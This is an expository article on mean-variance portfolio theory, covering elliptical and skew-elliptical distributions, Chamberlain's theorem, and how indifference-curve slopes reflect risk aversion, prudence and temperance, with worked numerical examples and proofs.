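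Elliptical distributions can have fatter tails than the normal. For example, if several normal risks share one random volatility, which is low in calm years and high in turbulent ones, their joint distribution is elliptical. The multivariate Student t is one such distribution. It isn't enough for each risk to be elliptical separately. The payoff from one fair coin flip is elliptical, because in one dimension the word just means symmetric, but the payoffs from two independent flips are not jointly elliptical.

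Owen and Rabinovitch (1983), in *On the Class of Elliptical Distributions*, brought this class into finance. They showed that it leads to two-fund separation, where all investors can hold the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much they keep in the safe asset. This holds because all investors who want more money prefer the highest mean at any given standard deviation. Suppose two uncorrelated assets both have expected returns 6 percentage points above the safe rate, with standard deviations of 20 and 30 per cent. The best mix is proportional to 6/400 and 6/900, or 9 to 4, whether utility is exponential or some other increasing function. Tobin had conjectured that any two-parameter distribution would give two-fund separation, but Samuelson, Borch and Feldstein found counterexamples.

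### Chamberlain's theorem

Chamberlain (1983), in *A characterization of the distributions that imply mean–variance utility functions*, identified the joint distributions that make expected utility a function of mean and variance for every utility function. The result applies when returns have finite variances, investors can hold any positive or negative amount of each asset, and initial wealth can vary. If there is a riskless asset, expected utility has this form for every utility function if and only if the risky returns are jointly elliptical.

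The calculation above proves sufficiency. To prove necessity, we recombine the risky assets into uncorrelated risks with mean 0 and variance 1. Any portfolio of these risks whose squared weights sum to 1 also has variance 1. If we add the same amount of safe wealth to each of these portfolios, they all have the same mean. If mean and variance determine the distribution, the portfolios must then all have the same distribution. The recombined risks therefore have the same distribution in every direction, so they are spherical and the original returns are elliptical.

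Without a riskless asset, an investor cannot use safe wealth to bring two portfolios to the same mean. Fewer portfolios share both a mean and a variance, so the condition is weaker. In the form that Framstad (2026), in *Weighted selection from elliptical distributions*, uses, it becomes

R = mV + ρAU.

V is a random variable with mean 1 and may be skewed. The direction U must be independent of V and ρ, but V and ρ may depend on each other. A portfolio's mean, q·m, is also its exposure to V. Given that exposure, the variance determines |Aᵀq|, so the mean and variance together determine the portfolio's whole distribution.

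Chamberlain's conditions are strict because they guarantee agreement for all utility functions at once. If utility is quadratic, agreement requires no restriction on the shape of returns. Whelan notes that these results do not establish whether a mean-variance portfolio is nearly optimal for one particular utility function.

### Independent risks must be normal

The two risks in the circle example are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first reaches its maximum of 1.414, the second must be 0. Jointly elliptical risks can be independent of each other only if they are normal.

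The proof uses the characteristic function φ(t) = E[e^(itX)], which identifies a distribution completely. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and jointly spherical. Because the pair is spherical, sX₁ + tX₂ has the same distribution as √(s² + t²)·X₁. Because the two are independent, the characteristic function of their sum is a product. Together these facts give

φ(s)·φ(t) = φ(√(s² + t²)).

φ, viewed as a function of the squared argument, therefore turns sums into products. Only an exponential does that, so φ(t) = e^(−ct²) for some positive c. This is the characteristic function of a normal distribution.

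The fourth moment shows the same thing. If a standardised risk has fourth moment κ, an equally weighted sum of two independent copies, rescaled to variance 1, has fourth moment (κ + 3)/2. The fourth moment therefore stays the same only if κ = 3, its value for a normal distribution. A fair coin has κ = 1, and the rescaled sum of two coins has 2. Each further doubling of the number of coins halves the remaining distance from 3, so a portfolio of many small independent risks is close to normal but not exactly normal.

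Sums of independent gamma variables with the same scale parameter do not stay in one location-scale family, although Guo and colleagues list them among the cases that do. The sum of two such variables is again a gamma variable, but its shape parameter is the sum of the two original ones, so its skewness is different. An exponential variable, which is a gamma variable with shape parameter 1, has skewness 2, while the sum of two independent exponential variables with the same scale has skewness 1.41.

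Stable distributions come closer, since by definition a sum of independent copies keeps the same shape. Eugene Fama found that two-fund separation holds for independent assets that share a symmetric stable distribution. An investor facing such risks can rank portfolios by location and scale, but the scale is not a standard deviation, because every stable distribution except the normal has infinite variance. Scales also combine differently, so splitting a stake evenly between two independent risks reduces the scale to 0.71 of its original value if they are normal (index 2), but only to 0.79 if they are stable with index 1.5.

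The restriction to normality matters most for background risk, a risk to wealth that a person bears but does not choose. Eichner and Wagener (2003), in *Variance Vulnerability, Background Risks, and Mean-Variance Preferences*, conclude that expected utility and mean-variance preferences are compatible with an independent background risk only if all the risks are normal, and they acknowledge the loss of generality. Assuming normality rules out logarithmic utility, even with a single risk. It is also unrealistic for a risk such as a house fire, which is independent of share prices but is a rare, large loss with a distribution nothing like a bell curve. Under a non-normal elliptical distribution, the risks can't be independent, so one would have to assume, for example, that fire losses and share prices are volatile in the same years.

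### Skewed returns

Many asset returns are skewed, which rules out an elliptical distribution. Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer (2021), in *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed*, nevertheless justify mean-variance analysis for some skewed returns when there is a riskless asset. They compare only portfolio returns, with weights on the safe and risky assets that sum to one, so initial wealth is the same in every comparison and nobody can add safe wealth to equalise two means. They prove that mean and variance then determine the distribution of every portfolio's return if and only if asset returns follow a particular skew-elliptical distribution. In effect, returns in excess of the safe rate must have the form mV + ρAU, where m is now the vector of mean excess returns.

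A small example shows what this allows. Let the safe rate be zero, and let V gain 2 with probability 0.9 and lose 8 with probability 0.1, so that it has mean 1 and variance 9. Let N be an independent fair coin worth +1 or −1. By mixing two assets, an investor with wealth w can choose any exposures a and b, and ends up with

y = w + aV + bN.

The mean is w + a and the variance is 9a² + b². For a given w, the mean determines a, and the variance then determines the size of b. The sign of b does not matter, so the mean and variance are sufficient even though V can crash.

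The example works because the coin earns nothing on average, so expected gains come only from exposure to V. If each unit of the coin instead earned ⅓ on average, three units would have mean 1 and variance 9, the same as one unit of V. But they would gain 4 or lose 2 with equal chances, whereas V gains 2 or loses 8. In the permitted family, an asset with twice the expected excess return must have twice the exposure to the skewed factor, and an asset expected to earn only the safe rate cannot be skewed.

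Two numbers are not enough for more general kinds of skewness. *Portfolio Selection with Skew Normal Asset Returns* (Gan, 2013) shows that investors need three funds instead of two when returns are skew-normal, a standard way of adding skewness to the normal distribution. For the wider skew-elliptical class, *Portfolio separation properties of the skew-elliptical distributions, with generalizations* (Framstad, 2011) finds that the number of extra funds equals the rank of the matrix that describes the skewness. A follow-up to the 2021 result, *Rehabilitating Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023), calls it a "widespread fallacy" that mean-variance analysis requires normal or symmetric returns. That is correct, but the permitted skewness must still be tied to expected returns in this one way.

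Chamberlain proved that returns must be elliptical when there is a riskless asset. Framstad traces the difference between this result and the 2021 theorem to initial wealth, which varies in Chamberlain's comparison. In the example, a person with wealth 100 who chooses a = 4 and b = 0 ends up with 108 or 68. A person with wealth 102 who chooses a = 2 and b = 10.39 has the same mean, 104, and the same standard deviation, 12, but less exposure to the crash. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is 103.12 for the first person and 103.28 for the second. The skewed family therefore needs a new set of indifference curves for each level of initial wealth, whereas with elliptical returns the same function V works at every level.

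## What do mean-variance indifference curves reveal about risk aversion?

When all available prospects belong to one location-scale family, V(σ, μ) is expected utility written in terms of σ and μ, so the shape of its indifference curves must reflect the shape of u. The slope S of these curves connects the two. The proofs below hold for any seed variable X for which the expectations exist.

### The slope as a weighted average

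Write y = μ + σX for final wealth. A small rise in μ adds the same amount to final wealth in every state, while a small rise in σ adds X times that amount. Differentiating V(σ, μ) = E[u(μ + σX)] therefore gives

V_μ = E[u'(y)] and V_σ = E[X·u'(y)],

and the slope is

S = −V_σ/V_μ = −E[X·u'(y)]/E[u'(y)].

If we multiply each outcome's probability by its marginal utility u'(y) and rescale the results to sum to one, S is minus the average of X under these new weights. For logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/y, so in the toss between 64 and 144, the lower outcome gets weight 0.692 and the higher one 0.308. Since X is −1 or +1, its weighted average is −0.385, and S is 0.385. This matches the formula S = σ/μ from the running example.

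Put differently, X + S has a weighted average of zero:

E[u'(y)·(X + S)] = 0.

Sinn uses this identity in the 1990 article, and most of the proofs below rest on it.

A risk averter's V falls with σ, as shown earlier, so S is positive and the indifference curves slope upward. The formula for V_σ also shows directly that V_σ is negative, because marginal utility falls as X rises and so its covariance with X, which equals E[X·u'(y)], is negative. *Stochastic Dominance Theory for Location-Scale Family* (Wong, 2006) proves this by splitting the integral at X = 0, and shows that a risk lover's curves slope downward. A risk-neutral person's curves are horizontal.

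S also has an upper limit. A weighted average of X cannot lie below the lowest value of X, so S is always smaller than the number of standard deviations between the mean and the worst outcome. For a fair coin that number is 1. A toss between 80 and 240 has a mean of 160 and a standard deviation of 80. Compared with the toss between 64 and 144, it offers 56 more mean for 40 more standard deviation, or 1.4 per unit. No expected utility maximiser with a concave u demands as much as 1 per unit, and everyone who wants more money prefers the toss between 80 and 240 because both its payoffs are higher. Yet both tosses are efficient in Markowitz's sense, and the rule μ − (k/2)σ² with k = 0.05 prefers the toss between 64 and 144, the same fault as with the free lottery ticket. Wong reports that Meyer made a similar point in general terms, that expected utility maximisers never choose from the parts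 of a mean-variance efficient set that are too steep.

### Small risks

Near the vertical axis, where σ is small, u'(μ + σX) is approximately u'(μ) + σX·u''(μ). Multiplying by X and taking expectations leaves σ·u''(μ), because X has mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by marginal utility and changing the sign gives

S ≈ σ·r(μ).

Indifference curves are flat at σ = 0, and absolute risk aversion determines how fast they steepen as σ rises. Near σ = 0, the shape of the distribution does not matter. Adding up the slopes from 0 to σ gives ½σ²·r(μ), which is Pratt's approximation to the risk premium. With logarithmic utility, someone who has 100 for sure needs a mean of only 100.005 to accept a coin toss with a standard deviation of 1.

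The flat start depends on u having no kinks. If marginal utility dropped abruptly from 3 to 1 at wealth 100, the indifference curve would have a slope of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, even for the smallest coin toss around 100. Nielsen (1997), in *Monotone Risk Aversion*, proves that an increasing utility function with decreasing absolute risk aversion cannot have a kink. A person at a kink would be infinitely averse to small risks, and decreasing absolute risk aversion would require the same at every lower level of wealth.

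### How the slope changes

S has a simple formula in three cases. The table shows how the slope changes as a prospect moves in different directions across the diagram. In the table, m is the satiation point of a quadratic utility function and lies above μ.

| | Logarithmic utility, fair coin | Exponential utility, normal risk | Quadratic utility, any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope S | σ/μ | kσ | σ/(m − μ) |
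| μ rises | Falls | Stays constant | Rises |
| μ and σ rise in proportion | Stays constant | Rises | Rises |
| σ rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| σ and μ rise along an indifference curve | Rises | Rises | Rises |

One formula explains all of these entries. As a prospect moves, let D be the rate at which final wealth changes in each state. D equals 1 in every state if only μ rises, and X if only σ rises. The identity E[u'(y)·(X + S)] = 0 holds at every point, so its derivative along the path is zero:

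E[u''(y)·D·(X + S)] + (rate of change of S)·E[u'(y)] = 0.

Since u'' = −r·u', this becomes

rate of change of S = E[r(y)·u'(y)·D·(X + S)]/E[u'(y)].

Along an indifference curve, μ rises by S for each unit of σ, so D = X + S. The slope then changes at the rate

d²μ/dσ² = −E[u''(y)·(X + S)²]/E[u'(y)].

The square is never negative and u'' is negative for a risk averter, so the curve is convex, meaning it bends upward. Wong reaches the same expression by differentiating the ratio of two integrals. Tobin had shown convexity for quadratic utility and normal distributions, and Meyer and Sinn extended the result to all risk averters and all location-scale families. In the logarithmic example, the formula gives (μ² − σ²)/μ³, which is positive because σ is less than μ. With exponential utility and normal risk, the formula gives k.

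Convexity makes Tobin's diagram reliable. If the available choices lie on a straight line and the indifference curves are strictly convex, a point where the line is tangent to a curve is the only best choice. This guarantee does not extend to lognormal prospects, which do not form a location-scale family. Meyer cites Martin Feldstein's finding that even a risk averter's V can then have the wrong curvature, so an investor may do best by "plunging", or putting everything into one asset.

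### Greater wealth and absolute risk aversion

A sure gain moves a prospect straight up the diagram. With D = 1, the general formula becomes

S_μ = E[r(y)·u'(y)·(X + S)]/E[u'(y)].

If r is constant, it factors out of the expectation, and the remaining expectation is zero. The slope then depends only on σ, so the indifference curves are vertical shifts of one another.

If r varies, let y* = μ − σS be the level of final wealth at which X + S is zero. Subtracting the fixed number r(y*) from r(y) changes nothing, because it multiplies an expectation of zero. Hence

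S_μ = E[(r(y) − r(y*))·u'(y)·(X + S)]/E[u'(y)].

Final wealth y exceeds y* when X + S is positive. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, r(y) is then below r(y*). When y is below y*, X + S is negative and r(y) is above r(y*). The product of r(y) − r(y*) and X + S is therefore never positive, so S falls as μ rises. Under increasing absolute risk aversion, the two factors have the same sign, so S rises with μ.

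The converse holds because S/σ approaches r(μ) as σ shrinks to zero. If S never rises with μ at any σ, then r cannot rise with wealth, and the same reasoning covers the other two cases. So as μ rises, S falls, stays constant or rises according to whether absolute risk aversion is decreasing, constant or increasing, a correspondence that Meyer proved in 1987 and Sinn also found.

For the person with utility √y in the opening example, the indifference curve has a slope of 0.20 at the toss between 64 and 144. For a richer person with the same utility function, whose toss ends in 361 or 441, the slope is only 0.05, although the standard deviation is 40 in both cases. With logarithmic utility, the slope is 0.385 at the toss between 64 and 144, and adding 10 to both payoffs lowers it to 0.351. With quadratic utility and a satiation point of 300, the slope instead rises with the mean. At a standard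 deviation of 40, it is 0.20 when the mean is 104 and 0.42 when the mean is 204.

*Two-Moments-Decision Models and Utility-Representable Preferences*, a working paper by Finkelshtain and Bar-Shira, gives an argument for the same result that needs almost no calculus. If someone whose risk aversion decreases with wealth is indifferent between a prospect and a slightly riskier one with a higher mean, that person will prefer the riskier one after receiving the same sure sum with either prospect. The extra mean is then more than enough to compensate for the extra risk, so the indifference curve through the richer position is flatter.

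### Larger stakes and relative risk aversion

Multiplying every payoff by the same number multiplies both μ and σ by it, which moves the prospect outward along a straight line, or ray, from the origin. Final wealth then changes in proportion to itself, so D = y, and S changes at the rate

E[y·r(y)·u'(y)·(X + S)]/E[u'(y)].

The rest of the proof carries over with relative risk aversion, y·r(y), in place of r(y). Along rays from the origin, the slope S falls if relative risk aversion is decreasing, stays constant if it is constant, and rises if it is increasing. The converse follows from rays close to the vertical axis, where the slope at (tσ, tμ) is approximately tσ·r(tμ), which is σ/μ times relative risk aversion at wealth tμ.

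Both √y and ln y have constant relative risk aversion, so each function's indifference curves are scaled copies of one another. Quadrupling the payoffs of the coin toss from 64 and 144 to 256 and 576 leaves the slope for √y at 0.20. With exponential utility, relative risk aversion rises with wealth. If wealth is normally distributed, doubling both μ and σ then doubles the slope.

### A riskier position with the same mean

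The convexity of indifference curves does not tell us whether someone who already bears more risk demands more compensation for a further increase when the mean stays fixed, because the mean rises with risk along an indifference curve. The fixed-mean case arises when asset prices become more volatile, when people buy insurance, or when the state introduces redistributive taxes. Sinn studied it in 1990 as the case that earlier work had left open.

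A move along an indifference curve combines a step to the right with S steps up, so

d²μ/dσ² = S_σ + S·S_μ.

The left side is positive, and so is S. Under constant or decreasing absolute risk aversion, S_μ is zero or negative. S_σ must then be positive, so the person does demand more. In the logarithmic example, S_σ is 1/μ, and with exponential utility and normal risk it is k.

Increasing absolute risk aversion makes S_μ positive, and the argument no longer works. Sinn therefore returned to the identity. With D = X,

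S_σ = E[X·r(y)·u'(y)·(X + S)]/E[u'(y)].

The sign argument applies again, this time to X·r(y). If X·r(μ + σX) rises with X, then S rises with σ. Its derivative with respect to X is

r(y) + (y − μ)·r'(y).

When r' is positive, this can be negative only for outcomes below the mean. It is never negative if

r'(y)/r(y) ≤ 1/(μ − y) for every y below μ.

The left side of Sinn's condition is the proportional rate at which absolute risk aversion rises. For quadratic utility with satiation point m, absolute risk aversion is r(y) = 1/(m − y), and its proportional rate of increase is also 1/(m − y). Sinn's bound equals this rate when the satiation point is at the mean. If the satiation point is above the mean, absolute risk aversion rises more slowly and the condition holds. Sinn knew of no theoretical model whose utility function exceeded the quadratic rate, and concluded that the proposition covers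 all relevant cases.

A constructed example shows that some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose a person must repay a debt of 94 and has little use for money beyond that. Marginal utility is 1 up to a wealth of 94 and e^(−0.6(y − 94)) above it, so absolute risk aversion jumps from 0 to 0.6. A prospect pays 80, 95 or 108 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Its mean is 100, its standard deviation is 9.06 and S is 1.07. If we stretch the prospect by a fifth around its mean, the payoffs become 76, 94 and 109.6. The standard deviation rises to 10.87, but S falls to 0.88. This happens because the middle payoff has dropped to the level of the debt, where marginal utility is almost twice as high. Weight shifts from the worst payoff to the middle one, which is only mildly below the mean, so the weighted average of X becomes less extreme.

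The example needs at least three outcomes. With only two, S depends on the ratio of marginal utility at the lower outcome to marginal utility at the higher one, and stretching the prospect always raises this ratio for a risk averter.

Some published statements about how S varies with σ are wrong. Guo and colleagues write at one point in their survey that decreasing absolute risk aversion makes S fall with σ. Sinn proves the opposite, and the logarithmic example, where S = σ/μ, is a simple counterexample. The statement would be correct with μ in place of σ. Finkelshtain and Bar-Shira get decreasing absolute risk aversion right but appear to conclude that S falls with σ when absolute risk aversion increases, which is false for quadratic utility.

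The survey also claims that S rises with σ if and only if partial relative risk aversion rises with the amount at stake. Menezes and Hanson defined this measure as z·r(y + z), where z is the part of final wealth that is at risk. Since z here is σX, the "if" half is Sinn's condition. The "only if" half is false. If r(y) = e^(−y), then r decreases with wealth, so S must rise with σ, but partial relative risk aversion is z·e^(−(y + z)), which falls once z exceeds 1.

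### Comparing two people

Pratt's theory counts one person as more risk averse than another if their absolute risk aversion is at least as high at every level of wealth. The indifference curves give the same ordering. Let person 2 be more risk averse than person 1. The logarithm of u₂'/u₁' has derivative r₁ − r₂, which is never positive, so this ratio falls as wealth rises. Now evaluate person 2's marginal utility at person 1's slope:

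E[u₂'(y)·(X + S₁)] = E[(u₂'/u₁')·u₁'(y)·(X + S₁)] ≤ 0.

The inequality follows from the same sign argument as before, with the falling ratio in place of r. Rearranging gives S₁ ≤ −E[X·u₂'(y)]/E[u₂'(y)] = S₂, so person 2's curve is at least as steep at every point in the diagram. For example, at the toss between 64 and 144, the slope is 0.20 for √y and 0.385 for the more risk-averse ln y. Conversely, if one person's curves are always at least as steep, the approximation S ≈ σ·r(μ) shows that this person's absolute risk aversion is at least as high at every level of wealth.

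Comparing two people's risk aversion therefore requires only one family of prospects. *Parametric Characterizations of Risk Aversion and Prudence* (Lajeri and Nielsen, 1997) proves this as its first main result. If one person's indifference curves for fair coin tosses are everywhere steeper than another's, the first person is also more averse to every other risk, because the slopes for very small tosses determine r at each level of wealth.

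*Parametric characterizations of risk aversion and prudence* (Nielsen and Lajeri, 2000), the published version of that work, adds that the comparison holds even when initial wealth is random, as long as all the risks belong to the family. At a point where σ is positive, a person already bears some risk, and S is the extra expected wealth they need per unit of σ to accept slightly more.

Nielsen also treats a change in wealth as a comparison between two people. Someone who receives a sure sum d behaves like a person with utility u(y + d), whose absolute risk aversion at y is r(y + d). If absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth, this second person is less risk averse than the original, so their indifference curves are flatter. Meyer's correspondence is therefore a special case of the comparison between people. The result for relative risk aversion follows in the same way, by rescaling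 wealth in u instead of adding to it.

With a fair coin, the slope has an especially transparent form. Let q be the ratio of marginal utility at μ − σ to marginal utility at μ + σ. Then

S = (q − 1)/(q + 1), where ln q = ∫ r(y) dy from μ − σ to μ + σ.

S depends only on the total absolute risk aversion over the interval between the two outcomes. Raising μ moves the interval to higher wealth levels, which reduces the total if r is decreasing. Raising σ widens the interval, which increases the total for every risk averter. For logarithmic utility, the toss between 64 and 144 has q = 144/64 = 2.25, so S = 1.25/3.25, which is again 0.385.

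### Estimating risk aversion from the slope

Dividing an observed slope S by σ can give an estimate of a person's absolute risk aversion that is much too high or too low, even where the mean-variance model is legitimate. The method is based on the approximation S ≈ σ·r(μ), and the extra assumptions behind the estimate hold only in very restricted circumstances. The economist O'Neill warns that several published estimates equate risk aversion in a mean-variance model with the Arrow-Pratt measure in this way.

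A person with exponential utility and k = 0.05 shows how large the error can be. Each prospect in the table has mean 104 and standard deviation 40.

| Shape of the prospect | S | S/σ |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin: 64 or 144 | 0.96 | 0.024 |
| Normal | 2.00 | 0.050 |
| −16 with probability 0.1; 117.33 with probability 0.9 | 2.96 | 0.074 |

The person's absolute risk aversion is 0.05 throughout, but an economist who observed only coin tosses would estimate it at less than half that, and one who observed only the rare large loss would overestimate it by about half. These errors largely disappear when the stakes are smaller. At a standard deviation of 1, the three estimates are 0.050, 0.050 and 0.053. With large stakes, an economist can still tell which of two people is more risk averse if both face prospects of the same shape, but must know that shape and the form of u to calculate r from the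 slope.

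## How do prudence and temperance appear in a mean-variance function?

Risk aversion depends on the first two derivatives of u. The third and fourth derivatives determine how people adjust their other decisions to a risk, for example by saving more or taking fewer other risks. A mean-variance function can reflect these two derivatives, even though it ignores a prospect's third and fourth moments.

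### Prudence

Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 200 to spend over two periods and earns no interest. Without risk, they consume 100 in each period. Now let a coin toss add 40 to second-period income or subtract 40 from it. The best plan equates marginal utility today with expected marginal utility tomorrow:

1/c = ½·[1/(s + 40) + 1/(s − 40)],

where c is consumption today and s = 200 − c is saving. The solution is c = 92.55 and s = 107.45, so the risk leads this person to save an extra 7.45.

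The reason is that marginal utility, 1/y, is convex. Losing 40 raises it by more than gaining 40 lowers it, so the toss raises expected marginal utility and makes saving more valuable. Under quadratic utility, marginal utility is a straight line and the toss would not affect saving. Hayne Leland and Agnar Sandmo had established by 1970 that precautionary saving requires a positive third derivative. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, added a measure of its strength. The precautionary premium ψ is the sure loss that has the same effect on saving as the risk:

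u'(μ − ψ) = E[u'(y)].

This is the equation for the risk premium with u' in place of u, so Pratt's approximation carries over:

ψ ≈ ½σ²·p(μ), where p(y) = −u'''(y)/u''(y).

Kimball named p absolute prudence. It is the absolute risk aversion of the function −u', which rises with wealth for every risk averter. For logarithmic utility, p(y) = 2/y, and a fair coin toss between 60 and 140 has a precautionary premium of 16, compared with a risk premium of 8.35.

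Prudence exceeds risk aversion here because absolute risk aversion is decreasing. Differentiating the logarithm of r gives

r'(y) = r(y)·[r(y) − p(y)],

so r falls with wealth exactly where p is greater than r. Kimball drew a consequence for insurance. The person in the example would pay at most 7.86 to be rid of the toss. At that price the insurance leaves them no better off, yet they now consume 96.07 today instead of 92.55. If prudence also falls with wealth, income risk raises the share of any extra wealth that people consume at once. In the example this share rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

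### Temperance

Temperance is the desire to limit total exposure to risk. Kimball (1991) describes in *Precautionary Motives for Holding Assets* how it can lead someone who faces an unavoidable risk to reduce other risks, even independent ones. Its measure is −u''''/u''', which equals 3/y for logarithmic utility.

Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, define prudence and temperance by choices between simple lotteries. Suppose someone with 120 has an even chance of losing 40, and must also accept a fair coin toss to win or lose 40 in one of the two cases. A prudent person prefers to face the toss in the case without the loss. This gives them 80 with probability ¾ or 160 with probability ¼. Facing the toss after the loss would instead give them 120 with probability ¾ or 40 with probability ¼. These two prospects also appeared earlier, in the explanation of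 why only quadratic utility works for all prospects. A person with logarithmic utility prefers the first.

For temperance, a second independent toss replaces the sure loss. Someone with 100 can face one toss for 40 in each case, or no toss in one case and two in the other. A temperate person prefers to keep the tosses apart. Under logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is 91.65 with one toss in each case and 88.01 with both tosses in the same case.

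Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger prove that a person has the first preference at every wealth level and for all such risks if and only if u''' is never negative, and the second if and only if u'''' is never positive. The proof uses the change in expected utility from adding a zero-mean risk ε,

E[u(x + ε)] − u(x).

This expression is negative for a risk averter. If u''' is positive, it rises towards zero as wealth x increases, so the risk does less harm to a richer person. If u'''' is negative, the expression is also concave in x. A second, independent risk then lowers its average, so the first risk does more harm when the second is present.

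### Why two moments are enough

In both examples, the two options have the same overall mean and variance, so a function of these alone cannot distinguish them. How, then, can V reflect prudence or temperance?

V depends only on a prospect's μ and σ, but that dependence can be as complicated as u requires. When σ is zero, V(0, μ) = u(μ), so V determines u and all its derivatives. Guo and colleagues observe that the higher derivatives of u describe more than preferences about changes in higher moments.

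Each lottery above mixes prospects from the coin-toss family without belonging to the family itself. Expected utility therefore values the lottery by averaging V over its parts. For the prudence example, the comparison is

½·[V(0, 80) + V(40, 120)] > ½·[V(0, 120) + V(40, 80)].

The toss lowers expected utility by 0.059 at a mean of 120 and by 0.144 at a mean of 80. Prudence thus appears in V as a positive cross-derivative, V_σμ, which means that risk lowers expected utility less when the mean is higher.

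### The slopes Sₙ

The derivative of V with respect to μ is

V_μ(σ, μ) = E[u'(μ + σX)].

This is itself a two-moment function, with u' where V has u. Every earlier result that connects u with V therefore also connects −u' with −V_μ, one derivative higher. Eichner and Wagener (2005), in *Measures of risk attitude*, developed these correspondences for every order. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, the measures for u are

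Aₙ(y) = −u⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(y)/u⁽ⁿ⁾(y),

where u⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative. A₁ is absolute risk aversion, A₂ absolute prudence and A₃ absolute temperance. The matching slopes are

Sₙ(σ, μ) = −(∂ⁿV/∂σ∂μⁿ⁻¹)/(∂ⁿV/∂μⁿ).

S₁ is the slope S of an indifference curve. If the nth derivative of u never changes sign, Aₙ is never negative exactly when Sₙ is never negative, and Aₙ falls as wealth rises exactly when Sₙ falls as μ rises.

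For n = 2, differentiating V_μ gives V_μμ = E[u''(y)] and V_μσ = E[X·u''(y)], so

S₂ = −V_μσ/V_μμ = −E[X·u''(y)]/E[u''(y)].

Like S₁, S₂ is minus a weighted average of X, but its weights are proportional to −u'' instead of u'. If u''' is positive, −u'' is largest at low wealth. Bad outcomes then get extra weight, so the weighted average of X is negative and S₂ is positive.

Expected marginal utility is constant along a curve with slope S₂. In the saving problem, S₂ is therefore the extra wealth per unit of σ that would keep today's consumption unchanged. To see how S₂ varies with μ, we put −u' in place of u in the earlier formula for S_μ:

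∂S₂/∂μ = E[p(y)·(−u''(y))·(X + S₂)]/E[−u''(y)].

The earlier sign argument, with p in place of r, then shows that S₂ falls as μ rises if and only if prudence falls with wealth. For small risks, S₂ ≈ σ·p(μ).

In the running example with logarithmic utility and a fair coin, V_μ = μ/(μ² − σ²), and differentiating it gives

S₂ = 2μσ/(μ² + σ²).

The table gives all three slopes at the toss between 64 and 144.

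| | Measure for u | Its value for ln y | Slope for ln y | Slope for √y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (n = 1) | −u''/u' | 1/y | 0.385 | 0.200 |
| Prudence (n = 2) | −u'''/u'' | 2/y | 0.670 | 0.543 |
| Temperance (n = 3) | −u''''/u''' | 3/y | 0.839 | 0.767 |

With exponential utility and normal risk, all three slopes equal kσ.

Kimball's relation between prudence and risk aversion also has a counterpart in V. Differentiating S₁ = −V_σ/V_μ gives

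∂S₁/∂μ = (S₂ − S₁)·V_μμ/V_μ.

V_μμ is negative for a risk averter, so S₁ falls with μ exactly where S₂ exceeds S₁. Decreasing absolute risk aversion therefore makes the curves of equal marginal utility steeper than the indifference curves. Sinn's result on how S₁ changes with σ, applied to −u', shows that S₂ rises with σ if a prudent person's prudence is constant or decreasing.

Unlike S₁, the slope S₂ depends on the scale used for V. The certainty equivalent √(μ² − σ²) ranks coin tosses exactly as ½·ln(μ² − σ²) does, so the two have the same indifference curves. But at the toss between 64 and 144, S₂ is 2.6 when calculated from the certainty equivalent and 0.67 when calculated from ½·ln(μ² − σ²). S₂ therefore measures prudence only if V is expected utility itself, not just any function with the same ranking.

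### Is utility concave in mean and variance?

Economists often assume that a mean-variance function is concave because this simplifies maximisation. If V is expected utility, it is concave in σ and μ for every risk averter, because it is the average of u(μ + σX), where u is concave and μ + σX is linear in σ and μ. Concavity in the variance v = σ² and the mean is a stronger property. Lajeri and Nielsen proved that for normal risks it holds if and only if absolute prudence is decreasing. The weak version proved here also allows constant prudence.

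Let W(v, μ) be expected utility as a function of variance and mean, so that W = E[u(μ + √v·Z)] with Z standard normal. Differentiating with respect to v gives E[Z·u'(y)]/(2√v). For a standard normal variable, integration by parts turns E[Z·u'(y)] into √v·E[u''(y)]. Hence

W_v = ½·E[u''(y)] = ½·W_μμ.

One derivative in v therefore does the work of two derivatives in μ, which gives

W_μμ = E[u''], W_vμ = ½·E[u'''] and W_vv = ¼·E[u''''].

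W is concave if W_μμ and W_vv are not positive and W_μμ·W_vv is at least (W_vμ)². The last condition becomes

E[−u'']·E[−u''''] ≥ (E[u'''])².

Prudence never rises with wealth exactly when (−u'')·(−u'''') ≥ (u''')² at every wealth level. In that case u'''' is never positive and |u'''| is at most √(−u'')·√(−u''''). The condition for concavity then follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (E[ab])² ≤ E[a²]·E[b²], with a = √(−u'') and b = √(−u''''). Conversely, as v shrinks to zero, the expectations of u'', u''' and u'''' approach their values at μ, so concavity implies that prudence does not rise there.

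The sign of the second derivative W_vv also indicates whether preferences are temperate. The variances of independent normal risks add up, so W is concave in v (W_vv ≤ 0) if a second independent risk does at least as much harm as the first. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger use this condition to define temperance. Eichner and Wagener find that, with normal risks, temperance is necessary for variance vulnerability.

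The theorem does not extend to other distributions. *More on parametric characterizations of risk aversion and prudence* (Eichner and Wagener, 2003) shows that decreasing prudence still has an equivalent in terms of mean and standard deviation, but that its equivalence with concavity in mean and variance "cannot be generalized". Guo and colleagues mistakenly credit Eichner and Wagener with proving the equivalence with concavity.

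The running example illustrates both results. Logarithmic utility has decreasing prudence, and S₂ = 2μσ/(μ² + σ²) falls as μ rises. But with a fair coin, W = ½·ln(μ² − v) is not concave. A sure 96 and the toss between 64 and 144 both have certainty equivalent 96. If W were concave, the toss halfway between them in mean and variance would be at least as good as a sure 96. That toss has mean 100 and variance 800, and its certainty equivalent is 95.92.

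The fourth moment explains the difference. If X is symmetric with fourth moment κ, then for small v

W ≈ u(μ) + ½v·u''(μ) + (κ/24)·v²·u''''(μ).

For a prudent person, concavity near v = 0 then requires temperance to be at least 3/κ times prudence. Under a normal distribution, κ is 3, so temperance must be at least as large as prudence, which is also the condition for prudence not to rise with wealth. With logarithmic utility, temperance is 1.5 times prudence, so κ must be at least 2. Logarithmic utility therefore fails the requirement for a fair coin, where κ is 1, and for a uniform distribution, where κ is 1.8.

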